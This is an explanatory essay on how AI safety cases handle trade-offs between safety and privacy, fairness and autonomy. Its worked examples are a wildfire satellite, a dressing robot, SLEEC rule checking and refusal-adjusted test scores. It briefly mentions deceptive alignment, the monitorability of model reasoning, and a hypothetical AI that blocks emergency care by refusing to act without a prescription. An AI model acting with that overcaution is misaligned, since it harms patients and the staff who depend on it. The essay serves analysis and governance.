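# Ethical Trade-offs in AI Safety Cases

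## What a safety case is and where other values enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, often because regulators require one before they can operate. Since about 2024, companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have also adopted the idea. A safety case is one type of assurance case, which is the same kind of argument made for any property of a system, including its fairness or overall ethical acceptability.

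Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four components: the objectives the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. They also say the case must make a claim about the outcome, so it is not enough for a developer to prove that its engineers followed a recognised standard or ran the best tests available. Readers presume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator then decides whether to go ahead.

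### A small case, written out

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. GSN has only a few kinds of element. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how the author splits a claim into smaller ones. Context fixes the definitions and operating conditions under which a claim holds. Solutions, at the bottom of the diagram, are pointers to evidence such as test results or records.

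For a small AI example, take a satellite that looks for wildfires, which Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, use to show how engineers derive safety requirements. A neural network on board examines each image and sends the location of any fire to a ground station, which alerts the emergency services. The engineers identified two hazards: the services miss a real fire, or they set out for one that does not exist. With plausible evidence filled in, the case could run like this:

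- Goal 1: the wildfire alert system is acceptably safe for the emergency services to use in the region of interest.
  - Context: the satellite, its imager, the region, the ground station, and a definition of "active wildfire".
  - Strategy: argue over each identified hazard in turn.
- Goal 2, under that strategy: the system's contribution to missed fires is tolerable. It finds 95% of the active wildfires that the instrument captures, places each within 200 metres of its true location, and alerts the services within three hours of the fire's start.
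  - Evidence: detection results on images the network did not see in training, and timings from a trial of the whole alert chain.
- Goal 3, under the same strategy: the system's contribution to false alarms is tolerable. It raises no more of them than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.
  - Evidence: a count of false alarms from the trial, set beside the existing service's record.

A critic can challenge any part of this argument. The engineers may have overlooked a third hazard, a concern that GSN users address in a separate confidence argument attached to the list of hazards. The test images might also have been clearer than those taken in a smoky August will be. The strategy matters as much as the evidence because it is where the author explains why these results should persuade anyone of Goal 1. Without that explanation, readers get a test score and a conclusion and have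 to guess at the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues complain that in one published frontier AI case, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

### From Windscale to Grenfell

The method is British in origin and owes its spread to accidents. As Habli and colleagues tell it, the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment a year later. The newest field is high-rise housing, where safety cases came in after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. (Researchers still dispute how well the method works, and the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 is the standard warning.)

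Regulators in each industry moved from prescribing how operators should build towards setting goals and letting operators choose how to meet them. They reasoned that operators know their own plant best and that fixed rules fall behind a fast-changing technology. That reasoning applies fairly well to AI. Goal-setting also shifts considerable moral discretion to the company, which now proposes the safeguards and, very often, is the first to propose how much safety is enough.

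### Why "acceptably safe" is a value judgement

The wildfire requirement of 95% lets the system miss one active fire in twenty. No test result can establish that this is the right number. Somebody has to weigh the cost of a better network, the harm false alarms do by sending crews to the wrong valley, and the harm late responses do to people near the fire. The false-alarm requirement also involves a choice, because it treats today's rate as tolerable on the ground that people already live with it. The 95% is also an average, so the system could pass even if most of the missed fires were in one district with heavy tree cover. Residents of that district would then bear most of the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

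According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers ordinarily eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. Regulators, users and developers then decide how much residual risk they will tolerate, such as the chance of a radiological spill that always remains at a nuclear plant. British regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, under which the person responsible for a risk may stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained. The main moral judgment is deciding when the effort is "grossly" disproportionate, and the people who bear that effort may well not be the people who benefit from it.

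The worked example from Feakins and colleagues illustrates this, perhaps more than they intended. A developer cannot remove everything relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from a model's training data. It therefore trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, and adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect. Training on human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users. Feakins and colleagues write that the "risk owner" may then choose to accept the extra sycophancy. The company is formally the owner of that risk, but users receive the resulting bad advice.

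Expressing a risk threshold as a number still requires judgement, but it makes the judgement easier to see. In a sketch of a frontier AI case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk, for illustration only, as a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A system could stay well below this threshold and still cause any number of accidents that each kill fifty people. Definitions of "catastrophic" also vary. Buhl and colleagues give tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars as examples of catastrophic damage, while Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 framework many frontier cases build on, refer to thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Although the two groups agree about most things, their figures differ by a factor of roughly ten for lives and a hundred for money.

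Another question is who decides. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for the safety cases it thinks developers should write before a frontier training run. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers should review each case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. The most cautious reviewer therefore determines how much risk is acceptable, which is a real safeguard, but all the reviewers work for the developer. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees risk decisions. As described, neither arrangement includes affected stakeholders, meaning any people or groups that gain, bear risk or lose control because the system is used.

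### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues at the University of York want authors to make these judgements openly. Their template, the BIG argument, calls for a safety case to be balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case addresses safety alongside privacy, equity and other ethical concerns, so that safety is not "unjustifiably achieved at the expense of other ethical values". An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical claims so that a reader can trace one to another. A grounded case follows existing safety engineering practice by starting from hazards, considering the setting and matching the effort to the risk.

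They illustrate integration with a reinforcement-learning system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can do serious harm. The first version of the model recommended a large jump in 35% of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients had made one in 3% of cases. The researchers added a penalty for large jumps to the function the model minimises in training, changed one of its inputs, and trained it again. The model then recommended large jumps in 8% of cases. A reader can trace the link between the danger to patients and the penalty in the function. The engineers who changed the function are not in a position to decide alone whether 8% is good enough when the clinicians' figure was 3%.

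The template passes such questions upward. It has four modules:

- The model argument for a single-purpose model, such as one that spots pedestrians, covers its data, training and testing.
- The model argument for a general-purpose model covers dangerous capabilities and the guardrails against them.
- The system argument covers the whole product in its setting, including monitors, back-ups and the people who oversee it.
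- The ethics argument sits at the top, and one ethics argument may rest on several system arguments.

Habli and colleagues give three reasons for putting ethics at the top of the argument. Keeping people safe is itself an ethical duty, safety claims are tied to claims about fairness and transparency, and trade-offs between principles are often unavoidable, so someone has to state and justify them. A trade-off here is a choice in which, among the available options, more of one value means less of another. Because lower claims in GSN exist to support higher ones, a team that has finished its model and system arguments still has to complete the ethical argument above them. The wildfire system could meet all its figures and still fail at the ethical level, because the people under the tree cover bear the risk and others get the benefit.

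Four principles from biomedical ethics organise the top module, which builds on PRAISE, the York group's pattern for principles-based ethics assurance. Beneficence is the duty to do good, and non-maleficence, where safety most obviously belongs, is the duty to avoid harm. Respect for human autonomy means leaving people appropriate control over decisions that concern them. Justice concerns how benefits, risks and constraints are distributed among everyone affected. In the template, it also brings the other three principles together, because the author must justify the trade-offs under it. Habli and colleagues suggest reflective equilibrium as one way to justify them, adjusting particular judgements, principles and facts against each other until they fit. Transparency is a fifth, supporting principle, which covers openness about how developers chose their data and built the system, and explanations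 that their recipients can use.

The principles overlap. Habli and colleagues describe intensive-care nurses who, under the written procedure, should have a prescription before they give an intravenous drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell them to give the drug and then write the prescription afterwards. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would take away the discretion staff use to keep patients alive, even though it would look like a safety measure. Here a loss of autonomy is a safety problem, and an author who discussed autonomy and safety under separate headings could miss it.

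A weakness of the template, which its authors acknowledge, is that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. An engineer can test whether something is "within 200 metres" but not, or at least not yet, whether it is "equitable across all affected stakeholders".

### What frontier AI cases leave out

Frontier AI safety cases mostly address a different question: whether a model could help someone build a weapon or mount a major cyberattack, or could itself escape human control. The most common early form is the inability argument, in which the developer lists dangerous capabilities, tests for each, and argues that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. For more capable models, the developer argues that safeguards will prevent such harm or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause it. Buhl and colleagues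 cover only catastrophic risk because companies' existing safety frameworks do the same, but they note that safety cases could address other risks.

Company practice has stayed close to that. OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and cover only reinforcement-learning runs, not deployment. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. The law reinforces this practice, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties its scope to "catastrophic" risk under California's frontier AI statute and "systemic" risk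 under the EU AI Act.

Fairness and privacy have no branch of their own in these arguments. Even critics mostly keep the focus on catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues fault frontier cases chiefly for concentrating on deployment, whereas safety engineers would build the argument from the first design decision to decommissioning. They also point out that a misaligned model could amplify bias or do psychological harm without causing a catastrophe, and they ask who decides which hazards count. Yet the top goal of their own GSN example is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and its two hazards are CBRN output and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

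### Narrow or broad

Critics tend to underrate the case for a narrow scope. Even Habli and colleagues grant that a narrow focus yields stronger and more detailed evidence. A tester can check whether a model gives working instructions for a pathogen, but nobody can check whether a general-purpose model is fair without first knowing what people will use it for, and its developer often does not know. Dangerous capabilities are a worry in almost any setting, so it makes sense to look for them in the model before anyone has built a product on it.

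Developers also have limited attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a survey of company policies, quotes one developer's reason for concentrating on the most urgent catastrophic outcomes "rather than spreading efforts" across theoretical risks. That developer counts an outcome only if it is catastrophic, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and plausible, with a causal pathway and a threat scenario that testers can simulate. A slow loss of privacy would almost never meet these criteria.

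Another argument for limiting a safety case to whether the risk is below a threshold is that developers then can't use benefits to bargain for more risk. If the case also weighs benefits, a developer can always find more of them. For example, a model that might speed up medical research has an enormous potential benefit, and a small probability of disaster looks smaller beside it.

The safeguards in a narrow safety case place burdens on people, and the case has no place to record them. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The sketch presents this as part of the system description. In the GSN example by Feakins and colleagues, the evidence for control of CBRN risk includes restricted access for users who have not verified their identity. Both measures may be justified, but the first puts people's conversations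 under surveillance and the second takes access away from people without the right documents. A reader could approve either argument in full without learning about these burdens.

Dealing with these trade-offs in separate documents makes each case easier to write and review, but the cases can contradict each other. *Annexe 5*, the guidance on assurance cases for AI from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), might seem to support separation. It makes fairness a top-level goal beside safety, and an author can build a separate case for each. But a safety team can then easily add monitoring while the privacy team promises less of it, each with a sound argument, and nobody notices the contradiction until a user does. Anyone who keeps the cases separate still needs somewhere to consider them together, and York uses the ethics argument for this.

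How much a narrow safety case leaves out depends on what the case is for. A training run in a sealed environment has no users to monitor or refuse, so an author who considers only escape and dangerous capability leaves out comparatively little. When the safeguards affect the public, a narrow scope is much harder to defend. A broad case can still keep the best feature of a narrow one, a firm limit on catastrophic risk, if its author sets the limit first and does not let benefits elsewhere justify exceeding it. The BIG template has room for such a limit but does not supply one. Its justice module weighs risks against benefits in general, so an author who wants to exclude some risks from that weighing has to write in the exclusion.

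## Finding the conflicts between safety and other values

An author has to search for burdens before deciding anything about them, because nobody can weigh a burden that is missing from the safety case. The search has four steps.

1. List the affected stakeholders. Users are the obvious ones. The list should also include people who share a space with the system, people who work alongside it, and people who cannot get it or whom it serves badly.
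2. List the safeguards: everything the safety argument relies on to reduce risk, such as monitors, refusals, identity checks, human oversight and secrecy about how the protections work.
3. Take each safeguard and each group in turn and ask four questions. What does the safeguard reveal about these people, and to whom (privacy)? Does it work worse, cost more or block more for them than for others (fairness)? What can they no longer decide (autonomy)? What can they no longer find out (openness)?
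4. Mark every cell where an answer names a cost, with a few words saying what the cost is.

Engineers can answer only some of these questions by testing the product. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, treat privacy, fairness and safety as software qualities that a team can specify and check in much the same way as reliability. They class transparency and accountability as matters of governance. For example, whether a user can find out who looked at a camera feed depends on the company's records as much as on the camera.

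A single column for "users" can also hide disagreement among them. Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, asked 1,099 people in Germany to rate versions of a tax-fraud detection system that differed on seven ethical principles. Overall, respondents gave the principles roughly equal importance, but clusters of them had quite different priorities. An author who writes that users accept a camera should therefore check which users do, and split the column if the answers differ.

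### The dressing robot

Habli and colleagues describe a robot that helps people with restricted movement to dress at home. It has to monitor and communicate with the user. Because dressing leaves the user partly undressed, it also controls the heating, curtains and lighting. The user may be vulnerable, so the robot is linked to a remote support team who can check that it is working properly. Habli and colleagues name the values at stake, including privacy, dignity and autonomy, but do not go through them group by group. The entries below illustrate how an author might do so.

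| Safeguard | User | Family and visitors | Care and support staff | People the robot serves badly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and sensors that follow the dressing | Privacy, dignity: images of an undressed body | Privacy: the camera records them without their consent | | Fairness: sensing may fail on bodies or clothes outside the test data |
| Automatic curtains and lighting | Autonomy: cannot have daylight when they want it | Autonomy, if they share the room | | |
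| Automatic heating | Autonomy: loses control of temperature and fuel bill | Autonomy: same house, same bill | | Fairness: some people cannot afford the heating |
| Remote support team | Privacy, openness: may not know who is looking, or when | Privacy: strangers may overhear them | Privacy: the system logs their work | Fairness: needs a good connection and a shared language |

Every row has an entry under the user, who gets help with dressing in return. Visitors are worse off because they appear on camera but get little or nothing from the robot. The justice module of the BIG template addresses this with a claim that the author has eliminated "unacceptable role combinations", such as a group that bears risk and gets no benefit. The module also includes a claim that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, and the last column gives the evidence for or against it.

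Authors make a claim even when they leave a cell empty. If the staff cell in the curtains row is blank, for example, the author is claiming that closed curtains cause staff no problems, and a carer who has had to check someone's skin for sores in poor light may well disagree. The rows also affect each other. Closed curtains stop people on the street from seeing the user, but they give the camera less light.

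The same search works for software that has no physical body. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, gives beginners a fictional conversation with a chatbot and asks whether the bot should send a safety alert to a third party, such as a parent or teacher. The alert is a safeguard, but it reduces the user's privacy. The exercise has no single correct answer because it is meant to get learners to spot the conflict and give reasons for a position.

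### Writing the norms as rules

SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) turn a table of concerns into constraints on behaviour that a robot can follow. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) credits the idea to Townsend and colleagues and describes each rule as a default response to an event, with optional "hedge clauses". Each hedge clause names a condition that overrides the default and sets a different response. The rules govern how the system reacts to circumstances but do not change its overall purpose.

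To write the rules, a team starts with high-level principles and a list of what the robot can do. Experts in law, ethics, care and engineering decide which principles apply to each capability and write a default rule. They then look for circumstances where the default would be wrong and add an exception for each. The team repeats this until the rules and capabilities are compatible. According to *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), if they never are, a compliant agent is infeasible, which is useful to know before anyone builds the robot.

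An invented rule for the dressing robot, written roughly in the formal language, could look like this:

```
when FallDetected then OpenVideoLink within 60 seconds
  unless userUndressed then OpenVoiceLink within 60 seconds
  unless userSilent then OpenVideoLink within 60 seconds
```

If the user falls, the support team gets a video link. If the user is undressed, the team gets only a voice link. If the user does not answer, the team gets video anyway. These three rules put dignity before a full view of the accident as long as the user can talk, and put safety first once they cannot. Readers may disagree with this balance, but they can see what it is and which rule to change.

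### What the checking software finds

Suppose the team adds a privacy rule that the robot must not open a video link for the rest of the day once the user withdraws consent to video. If a user withdraws consent in the morning and falls, fully dressed, in the afternoon, the robot both must and must not open the link. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a situational conflict, because the clash becomes unavoidable only after a particular sequence of events. In a vacuous conflict, a rule clashes with others every time it applies, as when one rule dims the lights at the start of dressing and another turns them up for the camera. A rule is redundant if the others already imply it. For example, the first line above already implies a rule requiring a video link when a dressed user falls.

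A careful person can find these problems in five rules by reading, but finding them in fifty rules with several deadlines is much harder. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) describes SLEECVAL, a tool that translates the rules into tock-CSP, a notation for processes that act in timed steps, so that a checker can search for rules that conflict or repeat each other. The same paper argues that classical logic can express SLEEC rules and gives a translation. The program in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) converts the rules into a form of first-order logic and uses a solver to determine whether any course of events could satisfy them together. If none can, it highlights the rules responsible. Besides redundancy and the two types of conflict, it checks for insufficiency, where the rules still allow something a stakeholder fears, and for rules so restrictive that the system cannot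 do its job.

Teams should resolve conflicts first, because conflicts make the other checks unreliable. If two rules clash whenever event A happens, a third rule about A will appear redundant, because anything follows from a contradiction. The checks may also miss a stakeholder's worry about what happens after A.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses LEGOS-SLEEC to analyze a case in which a patient changes their consent to partial tracking only while a system is tracking their vital signs outdoors. The new consent requires the tracking to stop, but the monitoring goal requires it to continue. The tool traced the conflict to two tasks, and then to the values from which the team had derived those tasks. Without a fix, the controller reaches what the paper calls a blocking situation. This is itself a hazard, because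 a stuck monitor serves neither the patient's privacy nor their health.

There is little evidence on how much the tools help people in practice. *LEGOS-SLEEC* reports a preliminary study with eight stakeholders. A study this small can collect complaints and suggestions, but it cannot show that teams find more conflicts with the software than without it.

The larger limit is that a checker compares only the rules it receives. It will find no conflict over the visitor on camera until somebody writes a rule to protect visitors, which is a good reason to draw up the table first. The rules also need triggers that the system can detect. Sensors can more or less establish that someone is "undressed", but deciding that someone talking to a chatbot is "at risk" takes judgement. Zhu and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can fully specify an AI system's goals and constraints in advance, so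 its developers have to keep validating it after deployment.

### Real conflicts and apparent ones

After listing the conflicts, an author's next job is to shorten the list. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) use "tension" for any conflict, "whether apparent, contingent or fundamental", in which it seems necessary to give up one value to realise another. Some tensions are strict moral trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of the other. But they argue that many tensions in AI come from the current limits of technology or society. They give the example of accurate models that nobody can fully interpret, where recognising the tension prompted research on reducing it.

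The dressing robot has conflicts of each kind. Its camera needs light, and the user needs not to be visible from the street. The robot can meet both needs by closing the curtains and switching on the lamps, which it also controls. Safety and dignity seem to conflict here only when the choice is badly framed as curtains open or closed. To catch such cases, an author can ask who drew up the options and whether the user, or someone with a different job, would have added one.

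Video is a harder case because the support team may currently need to see the room to tell a fall from a dropped coat. If the robot could reliably tell the difference, nobody would have to look, and most of the loss of privacy would be avoided. This conflict comes from the limits of current technology, or from the budget if a better sensor exists and the provider will not pay for it. An author should record which, because "not yet possible" and "too expensive" need different justifications. Even if the conflict is temporary, the person on camera still loses privacy in the meantime.

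A user may insist on standing to dress, knowing that she could fall, and not want a machine to stop her. Better sensors would predict the fall more accurately but would not resolve the disagreement, because she wants to make the decision herself. One test for such a conflict is whether anyone would still object if the technology worked perfectly. If so, the conflict is one of values, and somebody has to decide it.

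Where an author can put numbers on both values, the Pareto frontier separates bad options from hard choices. An option is on the frontier if no other available option is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Here are four invented ways to detect falls:

| Option | Falls missed, out of 100 | Hours of home video staff see each week |
|---|---|---|
| A. Floor sensor, no camera | 20 | 0 |
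| B. Staff watch during dressing | 12 | 7 |
| C. Robot analyses video and shares it only after a suspected fall | 5 | 0.5 |
| D. Staff watch all day | 4 | 40 |

Option B is off the frontier because C misses fewer falls and exposes the user less. A provider that defends using B as a painful balance between safety and privacy is mistaken, because C would give it more of both. A, C and D involve a real trade-off, and the frontier does not determine which of them to choose. The trade-off is not equally difficult at each step. Moving from A to C catches 15 more falls and adds half an hour of video, while moving from C to D catches one more fall and adds another 39.5 hours.

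Which options are on the frontier also depends on what the author chooses to measure. Suppose C costs three times as much as B. If the author adds price as a third measure, B returns to the frontier, and the conflict is between money and the other two values. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, claims that Astra is a "Pareto improvement" over earlier models because it handles harmful requests more safely and is also more helpful with legitimate ones. That is good evidence that the older models were not on the frontier for those two measures. But OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so the claim would fail if ease of monitoring were a third measure.

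### Value choices inside a test score

Conflicts between safety and other values can arise in the evidence about a system as well as in its behaviour. Those in the evidence are easier to miss because they look like questions of method. Martino Lena (2026) gives an example from the Astra card in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a question in a test of dangerous knowledge, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered correctly. OpenAI counts the refusal as a success. Martino Lena calls this a choice about whether to risk overestimating or underestimating the model's capability. She considers the choice defensible but objects that the card does not distinguish it from a technical decision.

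The card supports the main point. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which is OpenAI's "High" threshold. The card gives the raw score, which counts refusals as failures, and the adjusted score. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions. The last column applies SecureBio's method to OpenAI's figures, assuming that raw scoring marked every refusal wrong.

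| Test | Threshold | Raw score | Refusals count as successes | Refusals left out (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60.2% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43.1% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57.0% |

The choice affects whether Astra is above the threshold on only one of the four tests, which covers tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up only by working in a laboratory. OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests and treated it as High as a precaution. Raw scores would have put it above on two. The card does not specify how many tests trigger the High classification, so it is unclear whether the choice changed the result. SecureBio's method also puts the tacit-knowledge score above 80%, which makes OpenAI's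 reading look sensible as well as cautious.

Martino Lena is a little too harsh on the card. OpenAI explains that unadjusted scores can underestimate capability, calls the adjusted figure a "conservative upper bound" and reports both, so a reader can undo the adjustment. She is right about the labelling, though. The figure is an upper bound by arithmetic, but OpenAI chose to compare it with the threshold when it could have used a best estimate, and that is a decision about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. A score that is too high may lead to unnecessary restrictions on legitimate biologists, while one that is too low exposes the public to a risk that nobody has guarded against. OpenAI's choice favours the public, and a safety case could say so in a sentence.

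The adjustment also gives a model a higher score for refusing more, and a model that refused everything would get 100%. For this reason, OpenAI attributes some large jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside commentary, likewise calls the few large jumps likely artefacts of the adjustment. The adjusted scores are therefore a misleading measure of growth in capability from one model to the next.

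Testers can also partly avoid this dilemma. For its tests of the higher, "Critical" threshold, OpenAI reports results from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. With few or no refusals to interpret, testers have much less need to choose between the two errors. By the previous section's tests, then, the conflict in the High results depends on which version of the model the testers used.

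The Critical tests involve a different judgement, the choice of threshold, which is less conspicuous because the result reads as a measurement. In a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein's function, the threshold is a score of 0.60, which is a judgement like the wildfire system's 95%. Astra's best result was 0.40. OpenAI writes that setting this threshold is difficult and that it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

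### A public list of the choices

Martino Lena proposes that the EU AI Office, which can now demand documents from developers, should own a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which choices between safety and other values arise. Developers would record where each of their decisions falls in the taxonomy and the principles behind it, but would remain free to decide as they liked. The Office could then compare companies, see which positions cluster and ask the outliers to explain theirs.

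There is a strong case for comparing how developers settle these conflicts. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) points out that developers who face the same conflict may settle it differently, because guidance on trade-offs leaves much to their judgement. At present a regulator would have to find those differences in documents that each company organises in its own way. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to justify some decisions, such as their criteria for accepting a level of risk, but Martino Lena notes that it leaves them wide discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. If the regulator listed the decisions that developers must explain, companies could at least no longer choose which ones to include.

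The proposal does not set a standard for justifications, so a company could comply by filling every entry with boilerplate. A fixed list will also become outdated. Testers did not need a policy on refusals until developers trained models to refuse, and the next such choice may arise at a step that is not on the list. An open category for other choices would help if someone at the Office reads the entries.

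A more basic difficulty is that a choice can be both technical and value-laden. How to treat refusals, for example, is partly an empirical question, since testing a helpful-only model can show how many of the refused questions Astra would have answered correctly. If the taxonomy lists only "non-technical" choices, companies will argue that theirs are technical, and they will often be partly right. It would be more robust to ask companies for the result under each reasonable alternative, as the Astra card does by printing two scores, so that readers can see whether the choice mattered regardless of how it is classified.

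How much work the list adds depends on how well it fits existing paperwork. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, notes that the Code's Safety and Security Model Report already covers evaluation methods, the conditions of adversarial testing and the assessment of systemic risk. He argues for reporting that regulators elsewhere can also interpret and accept, so that companies need not prepare separate reports for each jurisdiction. A taxonomy that added a few fields to that report, naming the choice, the alternatives and the groups who bear each error, would take little work to adopt outside Europe. Anyone writing a safety case could include the same fields next to the table of safeguards without waiting for the Office.

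## Weighing safety against privacy

A developer has to examine what people type into a chatbot to find out whether anyone is misusing it. Chatbot safeguards therefore often reduce privacy, and most of the people affected are doing nothing wrong. The dressing robot could protect both safety and privacy by closing the curtains and switching on a lamp. A developer looking for threats in private conversations has fewer ways to protect both, though there are some.

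### What each safeguard reveals

How much privacy people lose depends on who learns what about whom. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company checks ChatGPT conversations. Software scans them first, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. If the software flags something, trained staff read it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, or OpenAI may close the account. A few cases are investigated further, and if OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it tells the police.

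At each step, the conversation reaches someone with more power over the user. A reviewer can get the user's account closed, and a police officer can go to the user's home. The later steps also require the company to keep logs, because nobody can look for a pattern in deleted chats.

Age estimation and identity checks reveal who someone is, or roughly how old, and a leaked conversation does far more damage with a name attached. (Identity checks also shut some people out, and collecting sensitive data to measure bias has a privacy cost too, but both of those are largely questions of fairness.)

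### OpenAI's ranking for teenagers

Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, admits in the first sentence of *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company's principles conflict, something developers seldom admit in public. He argues that conversations with an AI deserve the kind of protection society gives to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He also wants adults to be free to use the product as they like within broad limits, and minors to have significant protection. He puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers but gives no such ranking for adults. Their privacy is the rule, with exceptions for threats to life, plans to harm others and society-wide harm.

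To apply a rule for teenagers, OpenAI has to know which users are teenagers. Altman describes a system, then still in development, that estimates age from how people use ChatGPT. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the under-18 version, and in some cases or countries OpenAI may ask for identity documents. Altman calls this a "privacy compromise" for adults and considers it worthwhile. The adults who hand over their documents get little of the protection, and authors using the BIG template are meant to defend this kind of mismatch in its justice module.

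OpenAI's ranking of safety above privacy for teenagers is also less strict than it sounds. Parents who link their account to their child's cannot read the conversations, though a strict ranking would give OpenAI reason to show worried parents the whole transcript. When the software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents, but it tells them only what they need to support the child's safety. This seems better than applying the ranking literally, particularly for a teenager whose distress is about a parent. An author who relies on such a policy should describe what the company actually does, because "safety comes first" would justify almost any amount of monitoring.

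Altman gives no error rates for age prediction, and a safety case would need two, one for teenagers and one for adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system recognises 95% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. The under-18 version would then have 95 teenagers and 45 adults, and five teenagers would be using the adult version. Defaulting to the under-18 version in doubtful cases would leave fewer teenagers in the adult version, but more adults would have to accept the restrictions or prove their age.

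Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that teenagers will no longer receive practical details about weapons, even when they show no sign of violent intent. An adult whom the system misclassifies as a teenager would presumably lose access too.

An average error rate would hide the people who are hardest to classify, who are probably those just under and just over 18. There is also little evidence about what they want. Shrestha and Joshi (2025), in *Toward Ethical AI*, analysed answers about privacy from 227 parents, educators and AI professionals, who proposed, among other things, collecting data selectively and in proportion to need. The researchers also surveyed people aged 16 to 19 but left them out of the paper, partly because there were so few. The parents were volunteers and may not be typical, but they worried about companies holding data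 on their children, so an author cannot assume that parents will welcome every safeguard that requires more data.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people, five of them children, at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In June 2025 OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account, and OpenAI had banned it without telling the police.

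OpenAI considered referring the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that it did not meet the company's threshold, as Associated Press reported in *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The threshold was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI said it was cautious because over-enforcement can cause distress, for example when police turn up at someone's home.

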